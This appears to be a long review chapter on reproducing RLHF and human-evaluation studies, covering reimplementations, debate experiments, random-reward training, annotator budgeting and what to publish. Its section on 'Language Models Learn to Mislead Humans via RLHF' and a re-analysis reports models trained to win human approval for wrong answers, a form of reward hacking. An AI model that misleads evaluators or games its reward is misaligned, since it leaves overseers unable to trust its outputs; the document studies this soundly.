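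A model's name may not identify which version was used. *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026) lists the requested and returned names for 200 calls to each of five models, all made within about three minutes on 1 September 2026. For one model, both names were "mistral-large-latest", which can refer to a newer model later. The providers did not disclose their default settings, so the paper records them as unknown.

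Saving a language model's replies keeps part of a study repeatable even if the model later changes. Wang and colleagues published every reward function that their models wrote, so another team can rerun the training without contacting a provider. Asking the models for new functions is closer to re-collection, because it draws a new sample from a source that may have changed. It is also the only way to learn how often the method produces a good function.

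## What happened when experiments were repeated

OpenAI published the data from its 2020 study of forum summaries, including the annotators' comparisons, so other teams can test how much the results depended on OpenAI's own code. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, rebuilt the whole procedure, starting with training on human-written summaries.

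### A reimplementation of OpenAI's summarisation study

| Part of the 2020 study | What the repetition used |
|---|---|
| Forum posts and human-written summaries | The original files |
| Annotators' comparisons | The original files |
| Training code | New code, with the original as a guide |
| Language model | Pythia, an openly available family, with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters |
| Learning rates | One value for every stage instead of a separate search for each |
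| Human judges of the finished summaries | GPT-3.5 |

This experiment reimplemented the training stages. It also used new language models and a new judge, which makes it partly an extension test. Calling the data "the original files" also needs a qualification, because Stiennon and colleagues reported 64,832 comparisons, while the training part of the public dataset contains 92,858.

The main pattern held up: larger models did better at every stage. They wrote summaries that overlapped more with the human-written ones, made more accurate reward models and produced better policies. GPT-3.5 preferred the best policy's summaries to the human-written ones nearly 80 per cent of the time. The reward models agreed with other judges as follows:

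| Whose choices the reward model had to match | 1 billion | 2.8 billion | 6.9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators, forum posts | 62.8% | 66.9% | 68.9% |
| Annotators, news articles | 62.7% | 66.5% | 68.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | about 40% | 72.6% | 76.7% |

Huang and colleagues trained every model with four seeds. The standard deviation between seeds was at most 0.4 points on forum posts, so chance does not explain the improvement with size.

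Random seeds mattered much more for the policies. At the smallest size, two of the four runs failed, with KL divergences of around 50 and 85 from the starting model, far more than best-of-n selection produces. Both failed runs earned a higher reward than the others, even after the KL penalty, but GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the human-written ones less than 20 per cent of the time. Some of their text had no spaces between words. A team that trained only one policy at this size would have had about an even chance of concluding that the method doesn't work there.

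### Details that the original description left out

Huang and colleagues list 25 implementation details. Several concern the end-of-text marker, which also caused problems in the RewardBench program. If that marker is also used for padding, training ignores it, so the model never learns to end its summaries. Huang and colleagues avoided this by using a separate token for padding.

The reward model's outputs before the end marker are almost always negative and are not meaningful, so a summary without that marker has no valid reward. The new program has the policy generate a fixed number of tokens, cuts the text at the first end marker, and assigns a reward of −1 if there is no end marker. This penalty also discourages long summaries.

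Another detail affects the PPO algorithm itself, which limits each update by tracking the ratio

ρ = π_new(token) / π_old(token).

Before the first update the two policies are identical, so ρ should be exactly 1. Dropout, a common training technique that switches off random parts of a network, moves ρ away from 1 because the same model gives a different probability each time. It also makes the penalty for straying unreliable. Huang and colleagues therefore turned dropout off at every stage.

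A team working only from the 2020 paper would have got some of these steps wrong. The paper and OpenAI's code give different starting weights for the reward model's final layer, and Huang and colleagues followed the code. They had to infer other steps. OpenAI had trained its policies on a million summaries, but the dataset has only 116,722 training posts, so they guessed that the program went through the posts about 8.6 times. They also inferred the reward of −1 from the behaviour of OpenAI's released model and the earlier work of Ziegler and colleagues.

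Differences in summary length explained some of the apparent differences in quality. An optional step that rescales the rewards in each batch lowered the share of summaries that GPT-3.5 preferred, but it also made the summaries shorter. Among summaries of similar length, policies trained with and without this step did about equally well. Length also accounts for part of the advantage of reinforcement learning over training only on human-written summaries, although the policies trained with reinforcement learning did better at every length.

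### The human part of the summarisation study

Because Huang and colleagues reused OpenAI's comparisons, their results don't show whether new annotators would have given the same answers. The final evaluation also used GPT-3.5 rather than people as the judge. The two larger reward models agreed with GPT-3.5 more often than with the annotators who supplied their training labels, so GPT-3.5 may share some of the reward models' biases, such as one towards longer summaries. If so, it would rate the policies more favourably than people would.

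OpenAI had collected the reused labels in numbered batches, and the smallest reward model's accuracy ranged from 50.8 per cent on one batch to 77.1 per cent on another. The cause remains unclear because OpenAI had published little about how the batches differed.

A puzzle about the annotators' confidence ratings may have a simpler explanation. The largest reward model's accuracy at each rating was:

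| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79.5% | 71.8% | 67.4% | 58.9% | 58.1% | 65.5% | 70.4% | 76.5% |

The rating scale probably runs from a strong preference for one summary to a strong preference for the other, so 1 and 9 would both mean high confidence. Accuracy is high at 1, falls steadily towards the middle and rises again, and there is no rating of 5. Huang and colleagues read 1 as very low confidence and found the high accuracy there odd. If 1 does mean high confidence, a team that read the scale as they did and used the ratings as weights would give the least weight to some of the clearest labels.

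### Re-collecting human evaluations

The ReproHum project has tried the step that Huang and colleagues left out, collecting the human judgments again, though for a different kind of study. It organises laboratories to repeat evaluations from language research in which people judge the output of translation systems, text generators and similar programs.

Finding studies to repeat was difficult. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) report in *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* that only 13 per cent of the papers they considered had low enough barriers to repetition. The title names the main obstacles. The 13 per cent are studies that a laboratory could reasonably try to repeat, so the figure is not a success rate. These studies may also be more careful than average, because work is easier to repeat when the researchers document their methods and answer emails.

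Good documentation did not remove every problem. *With a Little Help from the Authors* (2023), a repetition of a study from the project, concerned a program that detects translation errors. It describes the original instructions as precise, yet the team ran into difficulties and finished only with strong support from the original researchers. The team repeated only the English–German half of the study because it lacked skilled annotators for English–Chinese.

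Another laboratory repeated an evaluation of explanations for fact-checking verdicts. Its report, *ReproHum #0087-01* (2024), lists vague criteria (a problem already seen with "truthfulness") and too little annotator training among the common flaws of human evaluation. A related series of shared tasks has invited teams to repeat evaluations since 2021. *The 2024 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz and Thomson, 2024) presents the results of the fourth round.

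ReproHum tests whether new people judge a system's output the same way. Huang and colleagues tested whether a model trained with new code on existing judgments learns the same thing. Neither shows whether a reward function would stay the same if the annotators changed. Testing that would require collecting the comparisons again with different annotators and training several reward models on each set.

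### Why studies of debate disagree

Debate elicits judgements about questions that an annotator cannot easily check. Two debaters argue for different answers, and a judge who has not studied the source picks one. The verdicts could serve as labels for a reward model. Two studies from 2022 found that debate did not help human judges with hard reading-comprehension questions, while two later studies had favourable results. None of the four closely repeated another, and each changed several parts of the protocol, so the later two are extension tests at best.

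Parrish and colleagues used a single round of arguments in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022). They recruited judges through Amazon Mechanical Turk with a test in which workers read a 3,500-word passage and answered 15 questions. Of the 140 workers who took it, 77 scored above the 85 per cent threshold. Judges could click on a quotation in an argument to jump to it in the text, but in most rounds they had only 90 seconds, enough to read fewer than 400 words at 250 words a minute. Some pilot rounds allowed 120 seconds.

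*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) found that a second round of arguments did not change the conclusion. The researchers hired judges through the freelancing site Upwork, rated 56 of 144 applicants as strong candidates based on two short pieces of writing, and then used pilot results to find the most accurate judges.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) found a more favourable result. It compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, right or wrong. With human debaters and advisers, judges did better after a debate (p = 0.04). The questions came from the hard part of QuALITY, a dataset of questions about long stories. On each question, most people with 45 seconds to look at the story had chosen a wrong answer, while everyone with unlimited time had chosen the right one.

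Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Their judges also answered QuALITY questions, with no time limit. The judges could not read the whole story, but a program checked whether the debaters' quotations appeared in it. To prevent judges from using information from earlier sessions, the researchers excluded stories that human judges had already seen, which left 200 questions.

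The results may conflict less than the titles suggest. The 2022 studies tested whether debate helps people answer questions, while Michael and colleagues tested whether it works better than consultancy, in which the judge hears one adviser who may be wrong. These findings could both be right. For example, if judges answered 65 per cent of questions correctly on their own, 65 per cent after a debate and 55 per cent after consultancy, debate would add nothing to what people can do alone but would still beat consultancy by 10 percentage points.

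Time and access to the text are also plausible causes. A judge with 90 seconds must choose between weighing the arguments and searching the story, while one with unlimited time can check every quotation against the text. However, Parrish and colleagues found in their pilots that a longer limit barely raised accuracy, so an extra half-minute is unlikely to be enough. Checked quotations could matter more because they stop a debater from winning with invented evidence.

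Poor selection of judges is a less likely explanation, since both 2022 studies screened their judges. Incentives are harder to rule out, because the writers' bonuses in Parrish and colleagues' writing rounds depended on the judges' answers. Such bonuses can reward persuasion, which helps judges only if the truth is easier to argue for than a falsehood. To separate these causes, a team would have to show the same debates to randomly assigned groups of judges and change one condition at a time.

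### A successful rerun with a different conclusion

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) later used the judgements from Khan and colleagues' debate study to train a reward model in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a paper that has itself been re-analysed. They tested whether ordinary RLHF makes a model better at convincing people without making it more accurate. The model chose one of two answers to a QuALITY question and argued for it. The researchers tried two reward models, one fitted to the debate judgements and a general one fitted to votes from a public chatbot website. They also trained a model to write programs, rewarding it for passing the two easiest tests of each program.

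People then judged outputs from before and after training. For the story questions, 35 evaluators from Upwork had the full passage and three minutes per question, and earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. For the programs, ten students had ten minutes and could run the code. Correctness barely improved, but approval did:

| Task and reward | Change in approval, in points | Wrong outputs that people approved, before → after |
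|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Stories, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs | +14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reran the training for stories with the general reward model. As in the original, the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. But the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, in about 98 per cent of its answers, so they looked for the reason in the code.

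They found that the program cut each story to 482 tokens, although the average passage has about 5,000. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, classified the shortened text as lacking the information needed to answer the question in 86 to 88 per cent of cases. The reward model received only the question, the two answers and the argument. Without the story, it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check whether it was right.

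Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full story. This required a newer language model, because Llama 2 could not read texts that long, and they also revised the prompts so that the model reasoned before it answered. As a control, they kept the new model and prompts but removed the information again:

| Language model and prompts | Access to the story | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
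| Llama 2, original prompts | Shortened for the policy, none for the reward model | about 50%, from about 52% |
| Llama 3.1, revised prompts | Full story for both | 72%, from 49% |
| Llama 3.1, revised prompts | Shortened for the policy, none for the reward model | little better than guessing |

The last two rows differ only in access to the story, so the missing text clearly prevented the model from learning to answer correctly. The cause of the reward hacking is less clear. Chandna and colleagues attribute it entirely to the missing information, but by their definition it had already disappeared in the control, where the information was still missing. Either the new language model or the new prompts must have stopped the reward hacking.

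Chandna and colleagues' definition of reward hacking may be part of the problem. It requires reward to rise while accuracy falls, but a model that starts near 50 per cent, the accuracy of guessing between two answers, has hardly any accuracy to lose. The control could still have learned to write more persuasive arguments for answers it had guessed. Settling that would require new human evaluators, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study.

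The replication also did not include retraining a model with the task-specific reward or on the programming task, where the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions. In the setting tested, the evidence no longer supports the claim that RLHF under normal conditions makes a model misleading. The original finding that people approved more wrong answers remains, but it applies to a model trained largely without the information it needed.

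Wen and colleagues replied that they limited information by design, since real evaluators lack the time to check long texts. But their evaluators had the text, and Khan and colleagues' judges had quotations that had been checked. The reward model had neither the text nor the quotations, so it could not learn the part of their judgement that depended on this evidence. Any study that trains a reward model on human verdicts can have this problem, however carefully it collects the verdicts.

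### Random rewards and the choice of base model

The base model a team starts from can affect a result even more than it did here. In 2025, Shao and colleagues trained language models to solve mathematics problems with rewards that a program normally assigns by checking the answer. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), correct rewards raised the accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 500 problems in MATH-500 by 29.1 points, and random rewards raised it by 21.4 points. Meta's Llama and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2 improved little or got worse with random rewards. Qwen's gains also largely vanished on problems from AIME 2025, a competition held after the model's release.

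Random rewards should teach nothing on average. If the reward R has no connection with the answer y, and b is the baseline that the algorithm subtracts from it, the average update is

E[ (R − b) ∇ log π(y | x) ] = ( E[R] − b ) ∇ Σ π(y | x) = 0,

where the sum runs over all possible answers. Their probabilities always add up to 1, so the sum cannot change.

One proposed explanation is that clipping, the limit on updates, upsets this balance. With a typical limit of 0.2, the algorithm stops raising a token's probability once it is 20 per cent above its old value, and stops lowering it once it is 20 per cent below. For a token with a probability of 0.9, the lower limit is 0.72, but the upper limit is 1.08, which a probability cannot reach. Clipping therefore limits random decreases in that token's probability but not random increases, so the model does more of what it already did most. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B,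 that included reasoning in the style of computer code, which may have helped it with mathematics.

Another explanation is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already seen the MATH-500 problems. When researchers gave it the first 60 per cent of each problem, it completed 54.6 per cent of the problems word for word or nearly so, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the training and again found that random and incorrect rewards helped Qwen but not Llama. On a new benchmark that Qwen could not have memorised, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

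*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examined the model that Shao and colleagues had trained and found signs of memorisation on MATH-500 but not on LiveMathBench, where accuracy rose only slightly. Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern as the older Qwen model, while Llama and OLMo showed no signs of memorisation.

Supporters of a third view give more weight to the model's general strength. They argue that the imbalance from clipping is too small for a model to learn anything from, and they report gains from random rewards in models outside the Qwen family. The studies used different prompts, clipping rules and models, and *Checking the Checkers* describes the question as open.

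Part of the apparent gain came from the starting score. *Reasoning or Memorization?* found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B did much worse with its official chat template than without it. If a model scores 50 per cent with the template and 70 without it, training that only teaches it to handle the template looks like a gain of 20 points. Much of the improvement in the actual experiment was of this kind, since training brought the model roughly back to its score without the template. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) adds that one of the conflicting studies left out the usual instruction to put the final answer in a box, which can also shift this model's starting score considerably.

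The prompt can matter even when it contains no problem to solve. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained OLMo 2 with random rewards on strings of random tokens. The outcome depended strongly on whether an instruction to solve a mathematics problem came before the string, as it did for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The instruction apparently elicited useful habits that some of the random updates then strengthened. Whether random rewards work therefore depends on more than whether the model is a Qwen model.

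These experiments used rewards from a checking program or a coin toss, not from annotators, but they expose a weakness in any comparison of elicitation protocols on a single base model. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards improved its MATH-500 score by almost three quarters as much as training with correct ones. Two sets of labels of very different quality could therefore produce similar policies, and a team might wrongly conclude that the choice of protocol hardly matters. Adding a second model family and a benchmark newer than both models would guard against this mistake, as would a control run with random rewards to measure how much of the gain needs no labels.

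## Designing and recording a study that others can repeat

Suppose a team can afford 5,000 labels and wants to know how often people prefer a new chatbot's replies to an old one's. It could ask 5 people to judge 1,000 pairs of replies each, or 20 people to judge 250 pairs each. A second team repeating the study with new people and new pairs would probably get a result much closer to the original if both teams used 20 people instead of 5.

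### Dividing a budget between items and annotators

The reason is easiest to see in a fully crossed design, in which every annotator judges every item. Count a choice of the new chatbot as 1 and a choice of the old one as 0. Each label then equals the overall average plus a deviation for the item, a deviation for the annotator and a residual that covers everything else. With N items and K annotators,

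variance of the mean = item variance / N + annotator variance / K + residual variance / (NK).

Item variance is large if the new chatbot is much better on some prompts than on others. Annotator variance is large if some people generally like the new chatbot and others don't. Suppose the item variance is 0.04, the annotator variance 0.02 and the residual variance 0.19. They add up to 0.25, the variance of a choice that goes each way half the time. The standard error is the square root of the variance of the mean:

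| Items | Annotators | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.064 |
| 250 | 20 | 0.035 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.029 |
| 50 | 100 | 0.032 |

With 5 annotators, the annotator term makes up 98 per cent of the variance, and even a million items would leave the standard error at 0.063. The best split makes the item and annotator terms equal, which happens when

N / K = item variance / annotator variance.

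Here the ratio is 2, so 100 items and 50 annotators do best. Using more items and fewer annotators is better when annotators hardly differ, as they might when they check sums against an answer key. If the annotator variance were 0.0001, 1,000 items with 5 annotators would give a standard error of 0.010, and 250 items with 20 annotators would give 0.014. Researchers can estimate the variances from a small crossed pilot. Wang and colleagues used the same calculation for reward functions and seeds instead of annotators and items.

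A team that treated all 5,000 labels as independent would report a standard error of 0.007, about a ninth of the true value for 5 annotators. Label-based tests like those of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues risk this mistake. If ρ is the correlation between two labels from the same person, n of that person's labels carry as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. In the example, ρ is 0.02/0.25 = 0.08. One person's 250 labels are therefore worth about 12 independent labels, and 1,000 are worth hardly more.

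In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) apply this formula to panels of AI judges. If the errors of ten judges have a correlation of 0.5, the panel is equivalent to fewer than two independent judges. They also prove that the judges' scores alone cannot reveal an error that all of them share. Comparing the panel with one stronger judge isn't enough to detect such an error either, because random errors by that judge look exactly like an error shared by the panel. Afrin and Shihab suggest two outside checks of different kinds, such as a program that verifies answers and a separate judge.

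In a crossed design, K is also the total number of judges. A team can instead have 100 people each judge a separate set of 50 pairs, which lowers the standard error to 0.016, less than that of any crossed design in the table. But because no two people judge the same pair, the team can't distinguish pairs on which people disagree from pairs that individuals find hard to decide. It also has to recruit and train 100 people.

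### What simulations add

Researchers at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology have studied the same trade-off in tests of which of two models better matches human ratings. They built on a simulator that Wein and colleagues published in 2023. The simulator generates human ratings and answers from two models. Model A's answers follow the same distribution as people's, and model B is slightly worse. Because A is better by construction, a good test design should detect the difference with few labels.

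Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, fitted the simulator to real datasets and varied N and K. With a fixed budget, as many as 100 ratings per item could be better than fewer ratings of more items, depending on the metric. More ratings per item helped when the metric was a model's average error, while more items helped when it was the share of items on which A's error was smaller than B's. If A's error on an item is 0.10 and B's is 0.12, a slight change in either number alters the average error but usually leaves A's smaller, so measuring each item more precisely does little to improve the second metric.

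The simulator treats ratings of different items as independent, so it contains no lenient or strict annotators. Extra ratings help here because they give a better estimate of what people think of each item, which is a different reason from the one in the formula. Homan and colleagues call the missing dependence between items a key limitation.

Two later publications turned these findings into advice. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2026) studied categorical ratings and found that, for every dataset, 1,000 labels or fewer were enough on at least one metric, almost always with more than 10 ratings per item. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) recommends more items for a team that only wants to know whether a model matches the majority vote, and more raters for one that wants to capture the full range of opinion.

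### Keeping track of who gave each rating

In May 2026, the same group dropped the assumption of independence. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, resampled real ratings instead of drawing them from a fitted distribution. They used three datasets:

- DICES has 350 chatbot conversations, and all 123 annotators rated the safety of every one.
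- The Stanford toxicity data contain 107,620 social media comments rated by 17,280 people, with the same people rating a batch of 20 comments.
- D3code has 4,554 texts rated for offensiveness by 4,309 people in 21 countries.

The researchers compared three ways of resampling:

| Scheme | How it draws a new dataset | Used on |
|---|---|---|
| Items and annotators | Draws items, then one set of annotators for all of them | DICES |
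| Annotators within items | Draws items, then a separate set of annotators for each | All three |
| Batches | Draws batches, then items and annotators within each batch | Toxicity |

Drawing annotators separately for each item loses track of who they are, so a strict person's ratings no longer hang together. The other two schemes preserve that link. To make model B, the researchers altered a fraction of the responses at random, 30 per cent in the main results. They then looked for the smallest budget that gave p < 0.05:

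| Data and metric | Result | Identity ignored | Identity kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICES, accuracy | p-value at 5,000 labels | 0.019 | 0.045 |
| DICES, average error | p-value at 1,000 labels | 0.020 | 0.032 |
| Toxicity, accuracy | Labels needed | 500 | 2,500 |
| Toxicity, average error | Labels needed | 500 | 1,000 |
| DICES, accuracy, 20 per cent altered | Labels needed | 25,000 | more than 50,000 |

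Accuracy means agreement with the most common human rating. Three other metrics on the toxicity data showed the same rise from 500 to 2,500 labels. The p-values in the "ignored" column are misleadingly low because they come from counting one person's related ratings as separate evidence. A team that planned its budget this way would collect too few labels and be too confident in the result.

The exact size of the effect is uncertain because the study tried only nine budgets. A reported requirement of 500 could be anywhere between 250 and 500, and one of 2,500 anywhere between 1,000 and 2,500, so the true increase could be between twofold and tenfold. Each p-value comes from 1,000 simulations, and the paper's table gives the smallest value across many settings of K.

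The results also only partly support the advice to collect more items rather than more ratings per item when accuracy is the goal. One rating per item was best on the toxicity data, but 40 were best on DICES and 100 on D3code. Part of this difference may be artificial, since each toxicity comment has only five ratings, and drawing 20 or 100 just repeats them. When the researchers cut DICES to five annotators, the results were much like those for the toxicity data.

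A team can't safely assume that 1,000 labels will be enough. Homan and colleagues compared models that were harder to tell apart, and needed at least 25 ratings for each of 1,000 items to reach significance on average error. On DICES, reducing the altered share from 30 to 20 per cent increased the number of labels needed for accuracy from 5,000 to more than 50,000. A team has to decide what difference it wants to detect before it can work out how many labels to buy.

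### When one rating per item is enough

Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) reached the opposite conclusion about K in their study of machine translation, *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*. They had professional translators mark errors in the output of 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese systems. Three translators rated every system's version of each of 181 documents, which gave nearly 140,000 ratings of short passages. The researchers then simulated smaller studies by drawing subsets of the ratings.

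The researchers counted a simulated study as successfully repeated if every significant difference in it pointed the same way in another. By this standard, one rating for each document was consistently better than two ratings for half as many documents. Differences between documents evidently caused more noise than differences between translators. These raters were experienced, and each study divided the work among several of them, so no study relied on one person.

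How the researchers assigned documents made a larger difference. Having one translator rate every system's version of a document roughly doubled stability for English–German, compared with assigning versions freely. A harsh translator then lowers every system's score on that document, so the harshness largely cancels when the researchers compare systems. Giving every translator an equal share of the work helped for English–German but hurt for English–Chinese.

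All the simulated studies drew on the same six or seven translators per language pair, so they don't show what a new group would conclude. Riley and colleagues also point out that a more stable ranking could be further from the true one. For example, if every translator disliked informal language, repeated studies would produce the same wrong ranking.

### Labels for training a reward model

These studies all concern test data. In training, a network learns from many items at once, and correct labels on similar pairs can outweigh an error on one, which favours labelling more items over collecting more labels per item. Homan and colleagues cite a 2014 paper by Lin, Mausam and Weld that recommends collecting more training items with one label each. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) reaches the same conclusion for classifiers when examples are cheap, provided that annotators are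 accurate enough. In *ActiveLab*, Goh and Mueller (2023) used a program to choose between relabelling an old example and buying a label for a new one, and trained more accurate classifiers with fewer labels.

Search engines show a similar pattern. *Training Dense Retrievers with Multiple Positive Passages* (2026) compared labelling one relevant passage for every query with labelling two, three or four for fewer queries, keeping the total number of labels roughly constant. The quality of the top search results fell as the number of passages per query rose.

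Direct tests of this trade-off on reward models are hard to find. One obstacle is that in some open datasets with diverse annotators, each annotator rated different responses, as *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) points out. MultiPref is an exception, in which a pool of 227 people provided four labels for each of 10,461 comparisons. Kaufmann and colleagues trained on one randomly chosen label for each comparison to imitate ordinary RLHF data.

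A team could use the same dataset to test the trade-off between more pairs and more labels per pair without hiring annotators. It would train some reward models on all 10,461 pairs with one label each and others on about 2,615 pairs with all four labels. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that drawing comparisons at random can leave an annotator with only one or two, so the sampling should account for who gave each label.

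Collecting extra labels per pair might help one fitting method more than another, because the methods' relative performance can depend on how many labels are wrong. In the simulations in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), Bradley–Terry reward models beat a classification-based alternative only when fewer than about 10 per cent of the labels were wrong. If annotators each mislabel 20 per cent of pairs and their errors are independent, taking the majority of three labels reduces the error rate to 10.4 per cent, which is close to that threshold.

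The budget also affects which labels are best to buy. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) assumed that a good label cost $1 and a poor one 10 cents, and trained classifiers on five tasks. Buying only poor labels worked best with $64 or less, buying only good ones worked best above $1,024, and a mixture worked best in between.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) found that adding 12 million unchecked preference pairs to a smaller set barely improved the reward model, while adding checked pairs improved it steadily. It did not compare one label per pair with several. Fewer than 20 trained annotators did the human part of the work, so any taste they shared could have influenced the reward model, however many pairs they judged.

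Which pairs to label is a separate decision, and the evidence on it conflicts. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) recommends choosing pairs whose predicted rewards are close and spending more of the budget in early rounds. Melikidze and colleagues generally got better results from pairs with a wide gap in quality. Both studies used artificial labels. The first study also assumes that every pair costs the same to label, although people probably take longer over close ones.

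A reasonable default is to collect one label for most training pairs, from as many annotators as the team can train properly, and to have several people judge a subset. The team needs that subset to estimate disagreement. Skywork's developers put the cost of a labelled pair at 10 to 70 cents. At that price, two extra labels on a tenth of 50,000 pairs would cost between $1,000 and $7,000.

A team building test pairs for a reward model can also collect more responses to each prompt. In the simulations in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024), accuracy predicted best-of-n results better when the same number of comparisons included more responses per prompt. This benefit faded quickly when the budget was small, and there was no clear benefit for reinforcement learning with PPO.

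### Seeds and annotators as units of repetition

Suppose a team trains one reward model on choices and another on ratings, then tests both on 10,000 prompts. The large test gives a precise comparison of these two networks. The team's claim, however, is about choices and ratings as methods, and it has only one example of each. All 10,000 results from a network depend on the same starting weights and data order, so they share its luck. For S seeds and P prompts, the variance of a method's average score is

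seed variance / S + prompt variance / P + residual variance / (SP).

Adding prompts does not reduce the variance between training seeds, just as having 5 annotators judge a million items does not reduce the variance between annotators. When a team compares training methods, the seeds are therefore the independent repetitions.

The RewardBench 2 scores of Melikidze and colleagues' reward models had a standard deviation of 1.1 points between seeds. With one run per method, the difference between two methods has a standard error of at least 1.6 points. Five runs per method reduce it to 0.7. A team needs about 6 runs per method to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of 2 points, and about 20 for a difference of 1 point.

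Pairing can reduce these numbers. If X and Y are the scores of two methods in matched runs, then

Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(X, Y).

A team can compare two methods with fewer runs by giving both the same starting model, training pairs and test prompts, which can make their scores correlate. If each method's scores have a standard deviation of 8 points, a correlation of 0.75 cuts the variance of the difference from 128 to 32, so the team needs only a quarter as many runs. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) uses this approach in a simulation of one-vote and five-vote labelling. In each of its 2,000 repetitions, the estimation methods use the same selected items and human judgements, and the larger samples contain the smaller ones.

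Two conditions can use the same seed numbers and still differ by chance. Wang and colleagues tested whether their language model wrote better reward functions with or without written descriptions of events. On KeyCorridor, success was 55.2 per cent with the descriptions and 86.8 per cent without them. Both conditions used the same five seed numbers, but the language model wrote new reward functions for each, so the shared seeds did not control for differences between the generated functions, which may have been the main source of variation. Similarly, in a comparison of choices and ratings, the same seed may produce different data orders if the two datasets differ in size.

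Repeating training with different random seeds also doesn't measure how much the results depend on which annotators took part. If twenty people supplied the choices and another twenty the ratings, training each reward model ten times shows how stable the fit is to those people's answers, but not what would happen with different people. To estimate that, a team can divide each group of annotators at random into smaller groups and train a separate reward model on each smaller group's labels. Every model then has less data, which may change the comparison. The team can instead resample annotators with replacement, keeping all of each person's labels together, and train again on every new sample. This takes more computing time but keeps the datasets close to full size.

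### Fixing the plan before collecting the data

A preregistration is a dated plan that researchers deposit in a public registry before they collect or analyse the data. For a study of elicitation methods, they should state the hypothesis, the main measure, the number of annotators and seeds, the rules for excluding people and answers, and the statistical test. They should also state when data collection will stop. Otherwise they can keep adding annotators until the result becomes significant.

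Exclusion rules need particular care because several of them usually look reasonable. A team might drop people who fail one attention check, fail two, or answer too quickly. If it tries five rules and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 23 per cent. The increase would be smaller if the rules kept mostly the same people, but the team would still be choosing a rule after seeing the answers.

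The timing of comprehension checks also matters. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ran theirs after the training that differed between groups, so the groups lost very different numbers of people. A team can put general checks before random assignment, so that people who fail leave before joining a group. If a check has to come later, the team should report the results with and without the people who failed it.

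Pilots let a team try different wordings, find misread instructions and estimate the variances needed to choose N and K before it fixes the plan. The pilot answers should stay out of the main analysis, because the team chose its protocol partly by looking at them. A short log of what changed and why is also useful to others. For example, it can tell a team running an extension test in a different language which earlier versions of a question confused people.

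Researchers can depart from a preregistered plan. *Specification Before Generation* had to replace a model that its provider withdrew, and Chen and colleagues added an analysis of length after writing their plan. Both papers reported the change, so readers could give the results appropriate weight. A detailed plan may be impossible for exploratory work or a first demonstration, in which case researchers can describe the work as exploratory.

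A plan also can't detect a faulty program, such as the one that cut the stories short in Wen and colleagues' study.

### What to release

Different kinds of repetition need different records:

| Record | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Every label, including excluded ones, with an anonymous identifier for the annotator | Rerun and reimplementation, with results calculated per person |
| Training and scoring code, settings and software versions | Rerun |
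| Results and logs for every seed, including failed runs | Rerun, with figures to check the new ones against |
| Full instructions, examples, recruitment, pay and a working copy of the interface | Re-collection |
| Answers to repeated items | Re-collection, with an estimate of how much answers change anyway |
| Prompts, exact model versions, settings, dates and raw replies | Rerun from the saved replies, or re-collection with new ones |
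| Frozen reward functions or reward model weights | Rerun of the policy training alone |
| Pilot changes and the reasons for them | Extension test |

Public benchmarks frequently omit annotator identifiers, according to Pandita and colleagues. Without them, nobody can estimate the annotator variance or group one person's answers in a statistical test. Publishing only the majority vote loses even more information, because a pair on which three of five people chose A looks the same as a pair on which all five did.

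A written protocol rarely captures everything that annotators saw. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues released their code, their data and the interfaces they used to collect preferences, so another team can show people the same screens in the same order. If researchers answer annotators' questions during the study, they should record those exchanges with the instructions.

Repeated items take up little of the budget. If 20 annotators each judge 15 pairs a second time, the team gets 300 repeats, enough to estimate a consistency of about 70 per cent with a standard error of roughly 3 percentage points. The retests described earlier suggest leaving at least a few days between the two judgements. If a second team's annotators disagree with the original ones, that team can compare the disagreement with how often the original annotators changed their own answers.

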